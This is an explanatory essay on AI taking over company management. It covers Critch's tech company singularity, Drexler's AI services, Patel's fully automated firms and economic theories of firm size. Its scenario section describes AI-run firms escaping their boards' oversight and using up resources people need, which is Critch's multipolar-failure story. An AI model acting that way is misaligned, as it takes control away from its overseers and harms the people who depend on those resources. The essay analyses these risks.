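# Automating company management with AI, and the idea of a tech company singularity

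## What it would mean for AI to run a company

Managing a company means directing other people's work by choosing what the company will do, finding the people and money to do it, and checking the results. Software has long handled parts of that job, such as payroll and shift rosters. AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by choosing their own actions and using tools, might be able to do the rest. An automated firm is a company in which AI makes most management decisions, whether or not people do other work in it.

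If AI ran a company and kept improving it, each improvement might make the next one easier, until the company outgrew all its rivals. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch coined the term "tech company singularity" for a point a company might reach this way. How likely any of this is depends a good deal on what managers actually do.

### The functions of management

The organisation theorists Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig (2014) argue in *What's "New" About New Forms of Organizing?* that every organisation, whether Wikipedia or a car maker, must solve four problems to exist. It must break its goal into tasks, match the tasks to people, reward those people enough that they join and make an effort, and give them the information they need to coordinate their work.

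Running a company adds two more jobs, which are answering to its owners and noticing when work goes wrong. O*NET's *Occupation keyword search*, part of the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, describes chief executives as setting a company's direction within guidelines from a board of directors. Peirce College's *Career Details* lists judging whether staff meet their objectives among the job's tasks, along with preparing budgets and approving contracts. This brings the total to six functions, which a chain of bakeries can illustrate.

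| Function | What it settles | Example decision |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | What the company will do, and which tasks that involves | Sell bread to supermarkets instead of opening more shops |
| Allocation | Which people and how much money go to each task | Give this year's one new oven to the busiest shop |
| Passing on information | Who learns what, and when | Warn the night bakers that the flour will come late |
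| Monitoring | Whether the work is going as it should | Look into a shop whose waste has doubled |
| Hiring and pay | Who joins, who leaves and what they earn | Promote a baker to shop manager, with a raise |
| Answering to owners | What the owners hear, and what needs their consent | Ask the board to approve a loan for a second factory |

Some management tasks look easier to automate than others. *AI automates routine management*, from the French business school HEC Paris, lists monitoring performance, coordinating workflows and summarising information as tasks that AI already makes cheaper and faster. It contrasts these with activities that depend on judgment, trust and timing. The distinction comes from the Harvard professor John Kotter, who holds that management keeps an organisation stable and leadership changes it. Most executives do both, so the distinction separates tasks within one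 person's job.

The list would also change if the workers were AI. Puranam and colleagues assume that an organisation's members can process only so much information and want something in return for their effort. AI workers also have limits on what they can process, but they draw no salary. In the essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines copies of one AI chief executive replacing all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, and concludes that the company would no longer have the problem of employees pursuing their own ends. This assumes that the copies want what the company wants. Patel concedes in a footnote that the same problem would get worse between shareholders and executives, since the AI executives would know everything about the firm while shareholders would know as little as they do now. If he is right, companies would have less trouble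 with hiring and pay and more with accountability to their owners. He gives his whole picture a 25% chance of being roughly right.

The law also affects that last function. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that in a fully autonomous production chain, a machine could take over most or all managerial discretion, and that directors might meet their duties without having a human check a tool that outperforms human specialists. It also cites legal scholarship that says a board that delegates to AI must keep some power to overrule it. On that view, people at the top of even a thoroughly automated firm could still overrule the AI.

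### From advice to direction

"AI in management" can mean a system that advises a manager, one that makes a single kind of decision, or one that decides what work the company does. These systems have very different amounts of control. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) made a similar distinction in *From Tool to Agent* after interviewing 16 American workers who dealt with AI systems at work.

The doctors in the study used software as an assistant. It flagged possible anomalies on a scan or suggested a diagnosis, and the doctor made the decision and answered for it. The bankers worked with what Lee and colleagues call an arbiter, an automated system that approved or refused loans. The bankers then had to explain the outcome to customers, often without knowing the reason. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other refused, and said he could offer them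 only an apology.

For the remaining five, the AI acted as a manager. It assigned shifts and resources or recommended a course of action that everyone expected them to follow. A recruiting director in this group was still formally allowed to disagree with the system's recommendation, but he said that once it had appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." So an AI can go from advising to directing without any change in its software, when a company starts asking people to justify departures from its advice.

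Even the system in the manager role did not run the company. Software that assigns staff to the bar or the till works within choices people have already made about what to sell and which branches to open. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes routine, short-term operational decisions, which draw on internal data, from strategic ones, which top management makes to gain a competitive advantage and which involve more ambiguity and more subjective trade-offs. Tactical decisions lie in between. Drawing up a shift roster is an operational decision. An AI that decides what work gets priority, what to stop doing and which market to enter is making strategic decisions, and an automated firm needs AI at every level.

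Widespread use of algorithmic management does not imply that any firm is automated. The OECD's employer survey, *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), defines algorithmic management as the use of software to automate, fully or partly, tasks that human managers traditionally did. In the United States, 90% of the firms surveyed had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. But a single tool was enough for a firm to count, and the OECD notes that such tools are not necessarily AI.

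### Critch's definitions

*Tech company singularities* (Critch, 2022) defines a fully general tech company as a technology company able to become "a world-leader in essentially any industry sector" with around one year of effort, once its board and chief executive have agreed to try. A tech company singularity is the transition of a technology company into a fully general one. Critch wanted a milestone for forecasting, not a measure of how much management a company has automated. To avoid comparing an AI system with a human being, he compared companies with other companies.

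Critch defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as cognitive capabilities that fully generalise those of humans. Autonomous AGI is an artificial agent that can do essentially anything a human can, at least as fast, when it decides to do so based on a directive it has formed itself. He calls the move from merely narrow AI to AGI an AI singularity, which is distinct from a tech company singularity and could come before or after it. Safe AGI might bring about a tech company singularity, while unsafe AGI might prevent one by destroying the company or the world. Critch hopes companies will reach one with AI services, which perform bounded tasks on request, and without autonomous AGI.

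Whether a tech company counts as fully general depends on what it could do if its board and chief executive chose to, whereas an autonomous AGI decides for itself whether to act. A company that could take over the drug industry in a year but holds back, out of concern for public health or to keep regulators away, still qualifies. This makes the milestone hard to observe, because a company might pass it and keep selling advertising. Outsiders would then have to infer the ability from smaller things the company did.

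A fully general tech company need not be an automated firm, since the definition allows people to fill every management post. The two ideas are linked in practice because a company that wants to lead an unfamiliar industry within a year has to find expertise, build teams and coordinate them much faster than companies do today, and hiring and training people is slow. Patel's essay argues that a company whose best engineers and best teams are AI systems can copy them whenever it has the computing power. Someone who doubts that human managers could keep up with such fast growth will expect a fully general company to need automated management, but that is an argument about feasibility and does not follow from the definition.

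In July 2021, Critch predicted a tech company singularity between 2030 and 2035. In April 2022, he revised this to between 2027 and 2033. *Tech company singularities* gives both ranges but no probability for either.

### Hard cases for the definition

Readers of the post soon tried to break the definition, and some of their cases do real damage.

If Alphabet, Google's parent company, put 99% of its resources into buying coal companies, it would be a world leader in coal within a year. The question is whether that would make it general, and whether it would matter if Alphabet instead hired away all the companies' staff and bought the same machinery. Critch agreed that the question was important, and replied by defining a choice. The company has chosen once the board and the chief executive agree, and if the employees then refuse to go along, it has tried and failed. This doesn't settle whether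 a purchase counts. Read literally, the definition allows it, and so measures wealth in any industry whose leading firms are for sale. A rich company would still not qualify for "essentially any" sector, because some leading firms cost more than a buyer can raise, belong to governments, or can't be bought under competition law. A stricter wording that counts only leadership the company builds for itself seems closer to what Critch was after.

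Another reader asked which industries count. New sectors keep appearing, and fully general companies would presumably create many more. If each company had to be able to match everything the others could do, the standard would rise as fast as the companies improved. Critch answered that he meant the definition to be non-recursive, measured against industry as it stood in 2022. He granted that the year was a bit arbitrary and thought 2010 would have served about as well. With a fixed standard, though, as ordinary technology improves, a company of the 2030s could beat the miners and shipbuilders of 2022 while trailing those of its own day.

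The strongest objection compares two general tech companies, one that sets out to become a miner and one that sells AI research, planning and coordination to existing miners. The reader who proposed the comparison expected the seller and its customers to win, especially within a single year. A mining firm's success depends partly on its skill at getting permits from a particular government, and better software does little to speed up that process. On this view, general tech companies take a growing share of the economy by capturing the profits of other industries, without ever becoming world leaders in mining.

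If that is right, the definition can miss what it was meant to identify. A company might collect most of the profit in fifty industries and fail Critch's test in all fifty, because it could not have replaced the incumbents within a year. Someone who cares about economic power may do better to watch the share of income that flows to one company. Critch's test remains useful for the narrower question of how far a company's abilities carry over to work it has never done.

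### Three claims to keep apart

Critch's definition describes an end state but not how a company would reach it. The most dramatic way would be a company-level intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which a company's AI improves the company, including its ability to improve its AI, at a rising rate. A firm that gets 10% more productive every year is growing at an impressive but steady rate. An explosion would need yearly gains of something like 10%, then 15%, then 25%, which happens only if each gain speeds up the next enough to keep the rate rising.

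When AI developers discuss self-improvement, they usually mean improvement of the model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "full recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that can fully build their own successors. In the company-level loop, the whole firm improves, so better purchasing, quicker hiring or a cheaper source of electricity all count as steps, as long as they feed back into the AI. A developer could have a model that builds its successor while the rest of the company works as slowly as before.

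An explosion of this kind requires a good deal to be true at once, and it helps to separate the parts:

1. AI can perform the functions of management.
2. Companies that hand those functions to AI do better than companies that do not.
3. The advantage compounds inside one company, so that its lead keeps growing.

Watching an AI system do management work can establish that it is able to. Showing that companies gain from using it requires comparing companies, and showing that the gain compounds requires following one company's lead over time.

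AI can take over a function without the company gaining anything. Lee and colleagues interviewed two crew members at chains where a system assigned the work. One called it "a new manager" and said a person now came in about once a week to check that staff obeyed it. The other said that between checks the crew followed the system for a while, then went back to doing what they wanted because they did not really like it. Software had taken over assigning work there, but it is hard to see how a schedule improves a branch when the staff ignore it. Lee and colleagues did not measure output, so the chain may have gained anyway.

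AI can also benefit companies without giving any of them a lasting lead over the others. Suppose two supermarket chains buy the same AI system for ordering stock, and each cuts its waste by a fifth. Both gain an advantage over a third chain that still orders by hand, but not over each other. Once the third chain buys the system too, that advantage disappears, and most of the savings go to shoppers through lower prices. Even when a firm keeps a gain to itself, it may be unable to extend it across markets. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why exceptional corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market, and answers that they consist of people, who cannot be copied. Patel thinks AI firms will escape this limit because they can copy what works. But he does not think it inevitable that a single firm will take over the economy, because a company needs profit and loss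 to correct its internal plans, and one that grows too large may gradually stop providing what the market wants.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes an extreme case of compounding, in which one company comes to produce more than half the world's output. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which would give it nearly all the world's cognitive labour. Then it would need more than half the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a rival caught up. It could not buy that much, because the world's stock is worth about $400 trillion and even $1 trillion a year would be far too little. It would have to start with perhaps $1 trillion of equipment that builds more equipment. If that stock doubled every month for nine months, it would reach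 $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world's.

Forethought originally thought such speed unlikely, estimating that each doubling would take about a year soon after AGI. At that pace, the $1 trillion would grow to roughly $1.7 trillion in the nine months available. In a later note, Forethought says fast enough doubling is more plausible if the company has first been through a burst of AI-driven software progress. Overall, it considers it plausible but unlikely that one company would outgrow the world, and thinks this would require governments not to intervene. Forethought treats copying as the main obstacle for a country, but is less worried about it for a company, because a company can more easily refuse sales that would give its technology away.

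## Scenarios in which AI services take over management

Several writers have described how companies might gradually hand over their management to AI. Their scenarios show what would have to be true for this to happen, not that it will happen. The scenarios differ on whether the AI would be a set of limited tools or something more like an employee, and on whether people would keep making the top decisions.

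### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) proposed that a large collection of AI services could do everything people expected of a single artificial agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Writers on advanced AI had mostly pictured such an agent, a picture Drexler thought misleading.

One of his examples is translation. A translation service might draw on a deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but it takes in one text, returns another and is then finished. It has no use for a plan about the future of the world. From there, the argument goes roughly like this:

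1. People value AI for what it does for them, such as designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and no single task needs every ability.
2. Making a new service is also a task. Someone has to interpret a request, propose a design, build it, test it and watch how it performs in use, and AI can increasingly do each of these.
3. Once AI does them well, a company can get a system for almost any job by asking for one. The collection is then as general as a general agent would be, although no part of it is.
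4. AI research consists of tasks too, so better services speed up the making of still better ones, without any system having to rewrite itself.

Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. Someone could still build an agent with open-ended goals in such a world, but Drexler sees little practical reason to, since the services would already do the work.

Drexler thinks AI systems could automate the full range of tasks in medical research, including experiments and management tasks such as allocating resources and running projects. In a chain of bakeries, one AI service might forecast demand, another draw up the rosters, a third identify shops that waste too much flour, and a fourth coordinate the other three.

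Drexler expects people to keep making the strategic decisions, though. In missile guidance or financial trading, a human who insists on deciding may lose to a faster machine. Strategic decisions are less urgent and have higher stakes, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. Even in an emergency, an executive could scan the options and pick one on instinct. Drexler thinks senior people will hold on to their authority unless others force them out, perhaps after losing the trust of someone more powerful. This exception is large in a company, because a board can dismiss its chief executive whenever it loses confidence.

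In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks AI services would often take over management. He argues that once chief executives can't improve on the AI's strategic advice, companies have no reason to keep them. Companies would then join their narrow AI services into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous.

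Drexler's argument deals well with speed, but Ngo's objection is about the quality of decisions. If executives who overrule the AI do worse on average than those who accept its first suggestion, a board that cares about profit will want fewer overrulings. An executive who never overrules the AI may still be useful because the owners can hold them to account, but then the AI is making the decisions. A record of how those overrulings turned out would settle the matter.

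Ngo also doubts that work divides neatly into services. While writing his critique, he had to form an overall impression of Drexler's ideas and keep revising it, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that job. Whatever coordinates the services would need to understand the world broadly and follow complex plans over long periods, and so would look much like the general agent Drexler wanted to do without. This matters for management because planning and allocation are largely coordination. Drexler might reply that the coordinator could also consist of limited services, and Ngo thinks the real disagreement is over whether that design could compete. Drexler grants that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people may well build agents whose goal is to make money.

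AI development after 2019 weakened Drexler's case here. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after his report, points out that developers now train one large foundation model on broad data and adapt it cheaply to each task, instead of training a new system every time. Suppose automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, whereas a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation another $1 billion. The first task costs the same either way, but a hundred tasks would cost $100 trillion by the first method and about $1.1 trillion by the second. Once the general model exists, companies can therefore automate many kinds of work in quick succession, including management.

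The same post predicts that specialised models will survive where they are cheaper to run, as in translation, but suggests that the job of chief executive may benefit from generality far beyond the human level. It also predicts that only a few companies will be able to afford the best foundation models, and that they would then supply managers to everyone else. Drexler later accepted that language models, by combining so many abilities in one system, had significantly but not decisively weakened his claim that general agents would be harder to build.

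### The automated corporation, told from 2041

Drexler says little about how ordinary companies would come to be managed by AI services. *Looking back from 2041*, a scenario posted on the online forum LessWrong in 2024, covers this in a brief history of the automated corporation, written as if in 2041.

| Period | What changes |
|---|---|
| Mid to late 2020s | Workers consult AI every day, and managers rearrange work so that AI can do more of it |
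| Early to mid 2030s | Companies use AI to choose what to automate and how. People check the results at first, then AI takes over most of the checking |
| 2032 | The first companies without human workers appear, mostly as gimmicks, and do badly |
| The next few years | Automated management spreads quickly, between human boards above and human workers below |
| Mid to late 2030s | Many slow adopters go out of business because they can't match their rivals' prices |
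| Late 2030s | Cheap general-purpose robots take over much of the remaining physical work |
| 2041 | AI essentially runs most new companies. All but two countries still require human boards, whose members leave much of their work to AI |

In this history, many managers lose their jobs before the people they manage, because management can be automated without robots. The scenario assumes that companies can record what they want from each task in enough detail for AI to learn it, and that automation cuts costs so much that competitors have to automate too. For a while, the largest companies' advantage compounds. They have the most data on which management practices work, so they are in the best position to start new firms, and they grow into conglomerates until regulators break them up. Government action keeps one company from pulling away from the rest, and the scenario includes no economic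 limit that would do so.

The scenario is explicitly not a prediction. One reader questioned its timing, commenting that management consists of many tasks and that AI is unlikely to master them all at once. Tracking a project's timeline and setting a company's strategy, for example, differ in how much training data exists and how good the AI must be before anyone will use it. Many small companies can't afford a project manager and would happily use an automated one that was worse than a professional. If that is right, automated management will first appear where there was no manager to replace, so counting dismissed managers will not detect it.

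Critch's earlier *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a much darker scenario. Tech companies sell "management assistant" software that studies a firm's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that hold back from automating fall behind, and the software sometimes replaces even chief executives. The automated firms increasingly trade with each other, and their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Eventually, the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive.

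Critch then retells the story with programmers automated first and managers second, and it ends the same way. He argues that competition drives the process, so the order hardly matters. This seriously challenges Drexler's expectation that senior people will keep control. Each executive may prefer to keep control, but customers can leave for a company whose executives gave it up. The challenge works only if handing over control makes a company much more competitive, which is assumed without argument in both Critch's stories and the 2041 history.

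The scenarios differ most over what governments can do. In the 2041 history, regulators break up conglomerates, whereas in one of Critch's versions, countries with looser rules boom and stricter ones relax their rules or fall behind. In *Beware of the billion dollar business with zero employees*, Jerry Davis warns of "algorithmic corporations" that have no employees, exploit labour and manipulate prices, but he argues that governments have the tools to prevent them if they choose to.

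### Patel's firm of copies

*What fully automated firms will look like*, which Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in 2025, assumes AI that can already do basically anything a human can. It explores the advantages a company staffed entirely by such AI would have because its workers are digital.

Most of the gain comes from copying. A company could afford to give one AI engineer the equivalent of several doctorates and a close knowledge of all the company's software, because it would pay for the training once and use the result in thousands of copies. It could also copy a team that works unusually well together, as the early staff of SpaceX seem to have done, and assign the copies to a thousand projects at once.

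Not every copy would need all of the original's abilities. Distilling means training a smaller model to reproduce part of what a larger one can do, so that it costs less to run. A distilled copy in charge of a data centre might understand every component in the building but negotiate poorly. Patel expects such copies to differ more in their skills than in their factual knowledge, because facts take up very little storage.

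Patel's central AI would merge the experience of all its copies, through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). A human chief executive, by contrast, works from filtered reports and can't follow every product or customer. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for this AI. It could, for example, simulate how competition regulators would respond if Google bought eBay, then evaluate a thousand alternatives.

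Copying is the most certain part of Patel's scenario, because software can already be copied exactly. Merging what the copies learn is more doubtful. Patel predicts almost no miscommunication between the AIs, but in a footnote he suspects that a narrower channel might serve them better by forcing them to compress what they know into insight. The central AI also has to choose which lessons to keep. If one copy learns that discounts win loyal customers and another learns that they lose money, it has to decide where each lesson applies. More data may not settle this, and although profits eventually show which copy was right, they do so slowly.

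Some of what makes a company successful doesn't come from its workers. One reader of the essay gave supplier agreements and brand as examples of things that are hard to copy. Another pointed out that replacing an engineer also removes a customer from the economy, and wondered where demand would come from if every firm did the same. That is a problem for the whole economy, but it gives no single firm a reason to avoid replacing its engineers.

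Patel expects AI firms to grow much larger than today's firms, on the theory that firms expand when coordinating work inside them gets cheaper. He gives his scenario a 25% chance, assuming AGI is achieved, so for anyone who doubts that AGI will arrive soon, the chance of seeing such a firm soon is lower.

### Critch's case for steering

Critch, by contrast, thought that a tech company might become fully general before anyone built AGI if tech companies kept making systems for people to use. In his 2022 post, he argued that such a company could support regulation that prevents autonomous AGI, or develop AGI that stays under human control. He called these options humanity's best chance for survival. But the same company might let its researchers train agents to fight and outthink one another, and so produce the autonomous AGI he feared.

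Critch therefore wanted outsiders to steer companies towards comprehensive AI services. He thought scientists, regulators, investors and the public should shame companies that build flashy autonomous agents, so that they stick to useful products like the language model PaLM and the image generator DALL-E. The argument would differ for each group, and investors, for instance, would hear that uncontrollable agents have little use and that the scientists a company hopes to hire increasingly object to them. Critch said he had found such points fairly easy to make since around 2016.

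One reader replied that tech companies influence outsiders much more effectively than outsiders influence them. The reader added that people who work on AI policy mostly try to explain the risks honestly to decision-makers, and that governments already regard AI as vital to national security. Shaming a company is therefore unlikely to stop it from building something that a defence ministry wants to buy.

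Another weakness of Critch's plan is that it relies on autonomous agents being useless. Shame might work on a company that builds a dangerous agent with no practical use, but it has much less force once customers find that an agent saves them money.

### What developers sold in 2026

By 2026, customers could buy agents that work for long stretches. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced a service that keeps agents running for days and lets them divide work among subagents. In November, Anthropic published *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act. According to an August Wired report summarised in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), OpenAI was also testing an unreleased mode in which its coding agent, Codex, would set itself follow-up tasks and keep going until someone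 put it "to sleep".

Developers still sell these agents as a service, but the products have moved away from single, bounded tasks. Drexler, however, argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that "agentic" systems organise work on tasks and don't pursue goals of their own. He recommends that companies and governments use AI the way large institutions already run ambitious projects. Competing AI systems would draft plans, people would choose among them with advice from other AI systems, and specialised systems would carry out each part within a set budget.

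This pattern fits an agent that spends three days on a bakery chain's accounts and then stops, but it fits poorly if the agent runs indefinitely and finds its own next task, because no single request limits what it does. An agent that runs indefinitely is not necessarily an autonomous AGI in Critch's sense, since its abilities may be narrow and a customer may set its purpose.

*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, notes that he says little about when people would want agents. Management seems to be one such case. A service that answers requests can explain why a shop's waste has doubled, but only after somebody notices the increase and asks. Monitoring is worth paying for largely because it catches problems nobody has asked about, so a company that wants AI to do it has good reason to buy an agent that runs continuously.

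## Economic theory of why firms need managers and stop growing

AI management can let a company pull far ahead of its rivals only if human management limits companies today. Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether and how it does. The four accounts most relevant here disagree about what managers are for, and therefore about what would happen if managers became cheap.

### The boundary between firm and market

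Prices coordinate a lot of work without anyone giving orders. When flour gets more expensive in one city, merchants send flour there. But Coase observed in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that a worker who moves from one department to another inside a company does so because someone told him to. Coase wanted to know why companies replace prices with orders.

His answer was that using a market has costs, because buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employment contract replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within limits. This is especially useful when the buyer can't yet say what the work will be. For example, a bakery chain doesn't know in January which shop will be short of staff in June, so it hires someone and decides later where they will work.

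Coase gave two reasons why one big firm doesn't carry out all production. He thought that each additional transaction tends to cost more to organise than the last, and that overstretched managers increasingly put people and equipment to the wrong uses. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction costs it as much as buying in the market or leaving the job to another firm. He expected costs to rise faster when transactions were far apart or unlike one another. This poses a difficulty for Critch's fully general tech company, which would have to organise work as varied as mining and medicine.

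Coase held that any improvement in managerial technique tends to make firms larger, and cheap AI management would be a big improvement. But the same AI can also find suppliers, compare prices and draft contracts, which makes the market cheaper to use. If a company's first task costs $1 to organise in-house, its second $2 and its hundredth $100, and arranging any task through the market costs $60, the company does 60 tasks itself. If AI halves the in-house costs, the company does 120. If AI also cuts the cost of using the market to $15, the company does only 30, half as many as it started with. Coase made the same point in a footnote about the telephone, which he said would make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of using the market more than the cost of organising.

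### How fast a company can absorb managers

Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that management limits how fast a firm can grow but sets no fixed limit on its size. Managers are useful partly because they know the firm and have worked with one another, and a company can't buy that experience. Newcomers get it only by working alongside existing managers, which takes up those managers' time. Once the newcomers have settled in, the firm has more managerial capacity than its present business needs, which gives it a reason to expand again.

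Suppose managers can spare a tenth of their time for new managers, and each new manager takes up half of one manager's time for a year. A hundred managers can then absorb 20 new ones in a year. A firm that grows at the same rate as its management would take almost four years to double.

AI could remove this limit, because copying an AI manager also copies what it has learned about the company. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs call such knowledge machine-tacit in *Transformative AI and Firms*. A model can't put it into words, but copying the model's weights transfers it to another machine. People pass on tacit knowledge slowly. In 1985, engineers at Matsushita couldn't get a bread machine to knead dough properly. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer there, spent months as an apprentice to a hotel's head baker. She and the engineers then needed another year to make the machine twist and stretch the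 dough as he did.

But a copy has only the original's experience. A bakery chain that goes into shipbuilding has no experienced shipyard manager to copy. Its AI may know a lot about ships from its training, but it would still have to learn how the chain's own yard, suppliers and welders work. So Penrose's limit would weaken most for a company expanding its existing business and least for one entering an unfamiliar industry, which is the case Critch's definition is about.

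### How much one manager can run

Managers also differ in ability. Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, used this to explain why large and small firms exist side by side. In his model, a firm is one manager together with the workers and capital under that manager's control, and it produces

y = x · g(f(n, k))

Here, x is the manager's talent, n the number of workers and k the amount of capital. The function f has constant returns, so doubling workers and capital doubles f. The function g also rises, but more and more slowly, because one manager's attention has to cover a larger operation, and without this slowdown the best manager would run everything.

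It is easier to see what this implies if we leave out capital and write output as x · n^θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The economist Luis Garicano, explaining Lucas's model in an online thread, notes that g has to be a power function like this one if firms' growth is to be independent of their size, as it roughly is in the data. At a wage w, a manager who maximises profit hires

n = (θx / w)^(1/(1−θ))

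workers. With θ at 0.8, the exponent is 5, so a manager who is 10% more talented runs a firm 61% larger. Sherwin Rosen found a similar effect in firms with several layers, where the talent of the people at the top filters down the whole chain of command.

A company with exclusive use of a better AI manager would have a higher x, and a small advantage in talent produces a large advantage in size. AI might also spread its attention further than a person can, which would raise θ. At θ = 0.9, the same 10% advantage in talent makes a firm about 2.6 times as large, and as θ approaches 1, the limit on firm size disappears.

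If everyone can rent the same AI manager, however, the model gives the opposite result. New firms enter until none makes a profit, and each has θ/(1−θ) × c/w workers, where c is the cost of a manager and w is a worker's wage. If θ is 0.8 and a manager costs ten times a worker's wage, each firm has 40 workers. If AI reduces the cost of a manager to one worker's wage, each firm has four, because when managers are cheap it makes more sense to add another than to have one manage more workers.

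A "firm" here, though, means whatever one manager controls, and a single company could own thousands of such units. The units don't have to make the same product. Jovanovic (1993), who extended Lucas's model to firms with several products, points out that managerial know-how can serve more than one product at once. So the model is more informative about how many managers a company would use than about how many companies there would be.

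### Passing hard problems upward

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) treats managers as people who know the answers to hard questions. Workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialised problem solvers above them, so not everyone has to learn everything. This arrangement makes sense when it is hard to find out who knows the solution to a given problem. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

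AI could shift decisions to workers by making knowledge easier to acquire, or to managers by making it easier to ask them for help. A baker whose AI explains why the dough won't rise asks the manager fewer questions and decides more alone. If AI instead lets the manager answer each question in half the time, the baker has less reason to learn and can leave more decisions to the manager. In both cases, one manager can help more bakers.

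*Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) surveyed the research that followed and reported that early empirical work supported many of the theory's main implications. The theory explains little about other parts of management, such as setting pay, catching theft and answering to the owners.

### What a flatter company would save

The number of people who report directly to one manager is that manager's span of control. If AI takes over enough of the work of answering questions and checking results, each manager can have a wider span, and the company needs fewer of them. For a company with 10,000 workers, the arithmetic goes like this:

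| Layer of management | Managers with a span of 8 | Managers with a span of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| First, directly above the workers | 1,250 | 200 |
| Second | 157 | 4 |
| Third | 20 | 1 |
| Fourth | 3 | none |
| Fifth | 1 | none |
| Total | 1,431 | 205 |

The wider span saves 1,226 of 11,431 posts, about a tenth of the headcount. If managers earn twice as much as workers, it saves about 19% of the wage bill, minus the cost of the AI. Even abolishing every management post would cut headcount by only an eighth. These savings are useful, but a company can make them only once, and a rival can copy them. Economists call such a one-off rise in output a level effect, as distinct from a lasting rise in the growth rate.

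Larger gains would have to come from elsewhere, possibly from speed. If a request waits two days at each layer, a decision takes ten days with five layers and six days with three, and an AI manager might remove the wait entirely. Better decisions could be worth more. To match the saving in management posts, AI managers would have to raise the output of the 10,000 workers by about 12%, which doesn't sound absurd if the present managers often choose the wrong projects.

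The remaining possibility is that AI lets companies grow larger. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that a firm loses some control every time information passes through another layer. As *The Headless Firm* (2026) explains, his model multiplies control by a factor β, smaller than 1, for each layer. If β is 0.9, 59% of control survives five layers and 73% survives three. A company that could tolerate the losses of five layers could employ up to about 33,000 workers if each manager supervised 8 people, and 312 million if each supervised 50. It would run out of customers, capital or people to hire long before then, but the figures show why someone who thinks management layers limit company size would expect AI to matter so much.

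### Basic and advanced AI in a hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI to Garicano's hierarchy and worked out who would end up doing what. Each person in their model has some amount of knowledge, z, between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems that person can solve. Solving a problem produces one unit of output. Firms have at most two layers. A worker who gets stuck can ask a solver, and each question takes up a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. Since workers get stuck on 1 − z of their problems, one solver has time for

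n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

workers. If each question takes half a unit of the solver's time, that means four workers who can solve half their problems, or ten who can solve 80%. The most knowledgeable people become solvers, because there they can apply what they know to many workers' problems. The firm fails at a problem only when its solver does, so its output per worker equals the solver's knowledge.

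AI agents in the model all know the same amount, and every firm can rent them at the same price. Autonomous agents can be workers or solvers. Basic AI knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI arrived, while advanced AI knows as much as someone who was a solver. In a fuller version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs (2024) also trace the effects on firms. They illustrate the model with a population whose knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and with h equal to one half. The results below follow from their formulas for two-layer firms.

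| | Before AI | Basic AI, solves 42.5% of problems | Advanced AI, solves 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms per 100 million people | 23.6 million | 46.7 million | 29.3 million |
| Output of the smallest and largest firm | 1.5 and 8.5 | 1.1 and 3.5 | 1.7 and 13.3 |
| Output per worker in the least productive firm | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Most workers under one solver | 8.5 | 3.5 | 13.3 |
| Pay of the least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
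| Pay of the most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Basic AI supplies many cheap workers that need a lot of help. The best solvers switch to supervising them, and the more knowledgeable human workers become solvers for the remaining human workers, who now get worse advice than before. Firms become smaller, and the new ones are less productive. Firms also become less decentralised, in that workers solve fewer problems on their own and each solver can supervise fewer workers. Total output still rises because there are so many more workers.

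Advanced AI has the opposite effect. It gives the least knowledgeable workers a cheap and competent problem solver, and the weaker human solvers return to production, where they need little help. Firms become larger, more productive and more decentralised. If the AI is good enough, the largest firms each consist of one very knowledgeable person supervising AI workers. Ide and Talamàs measure a firm's size by its output, so a firm with one employee can count as very large.

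People who know exactly as much as the AI always lose. The most knowledgeable people gain whether the AI is autonomous or can only give advice, as long as it can't solve every problem, while the least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is good enough. An AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable most, since it can't compete with them for production work. But it yields less total output than autonomous AI, because some computing power goes unused.

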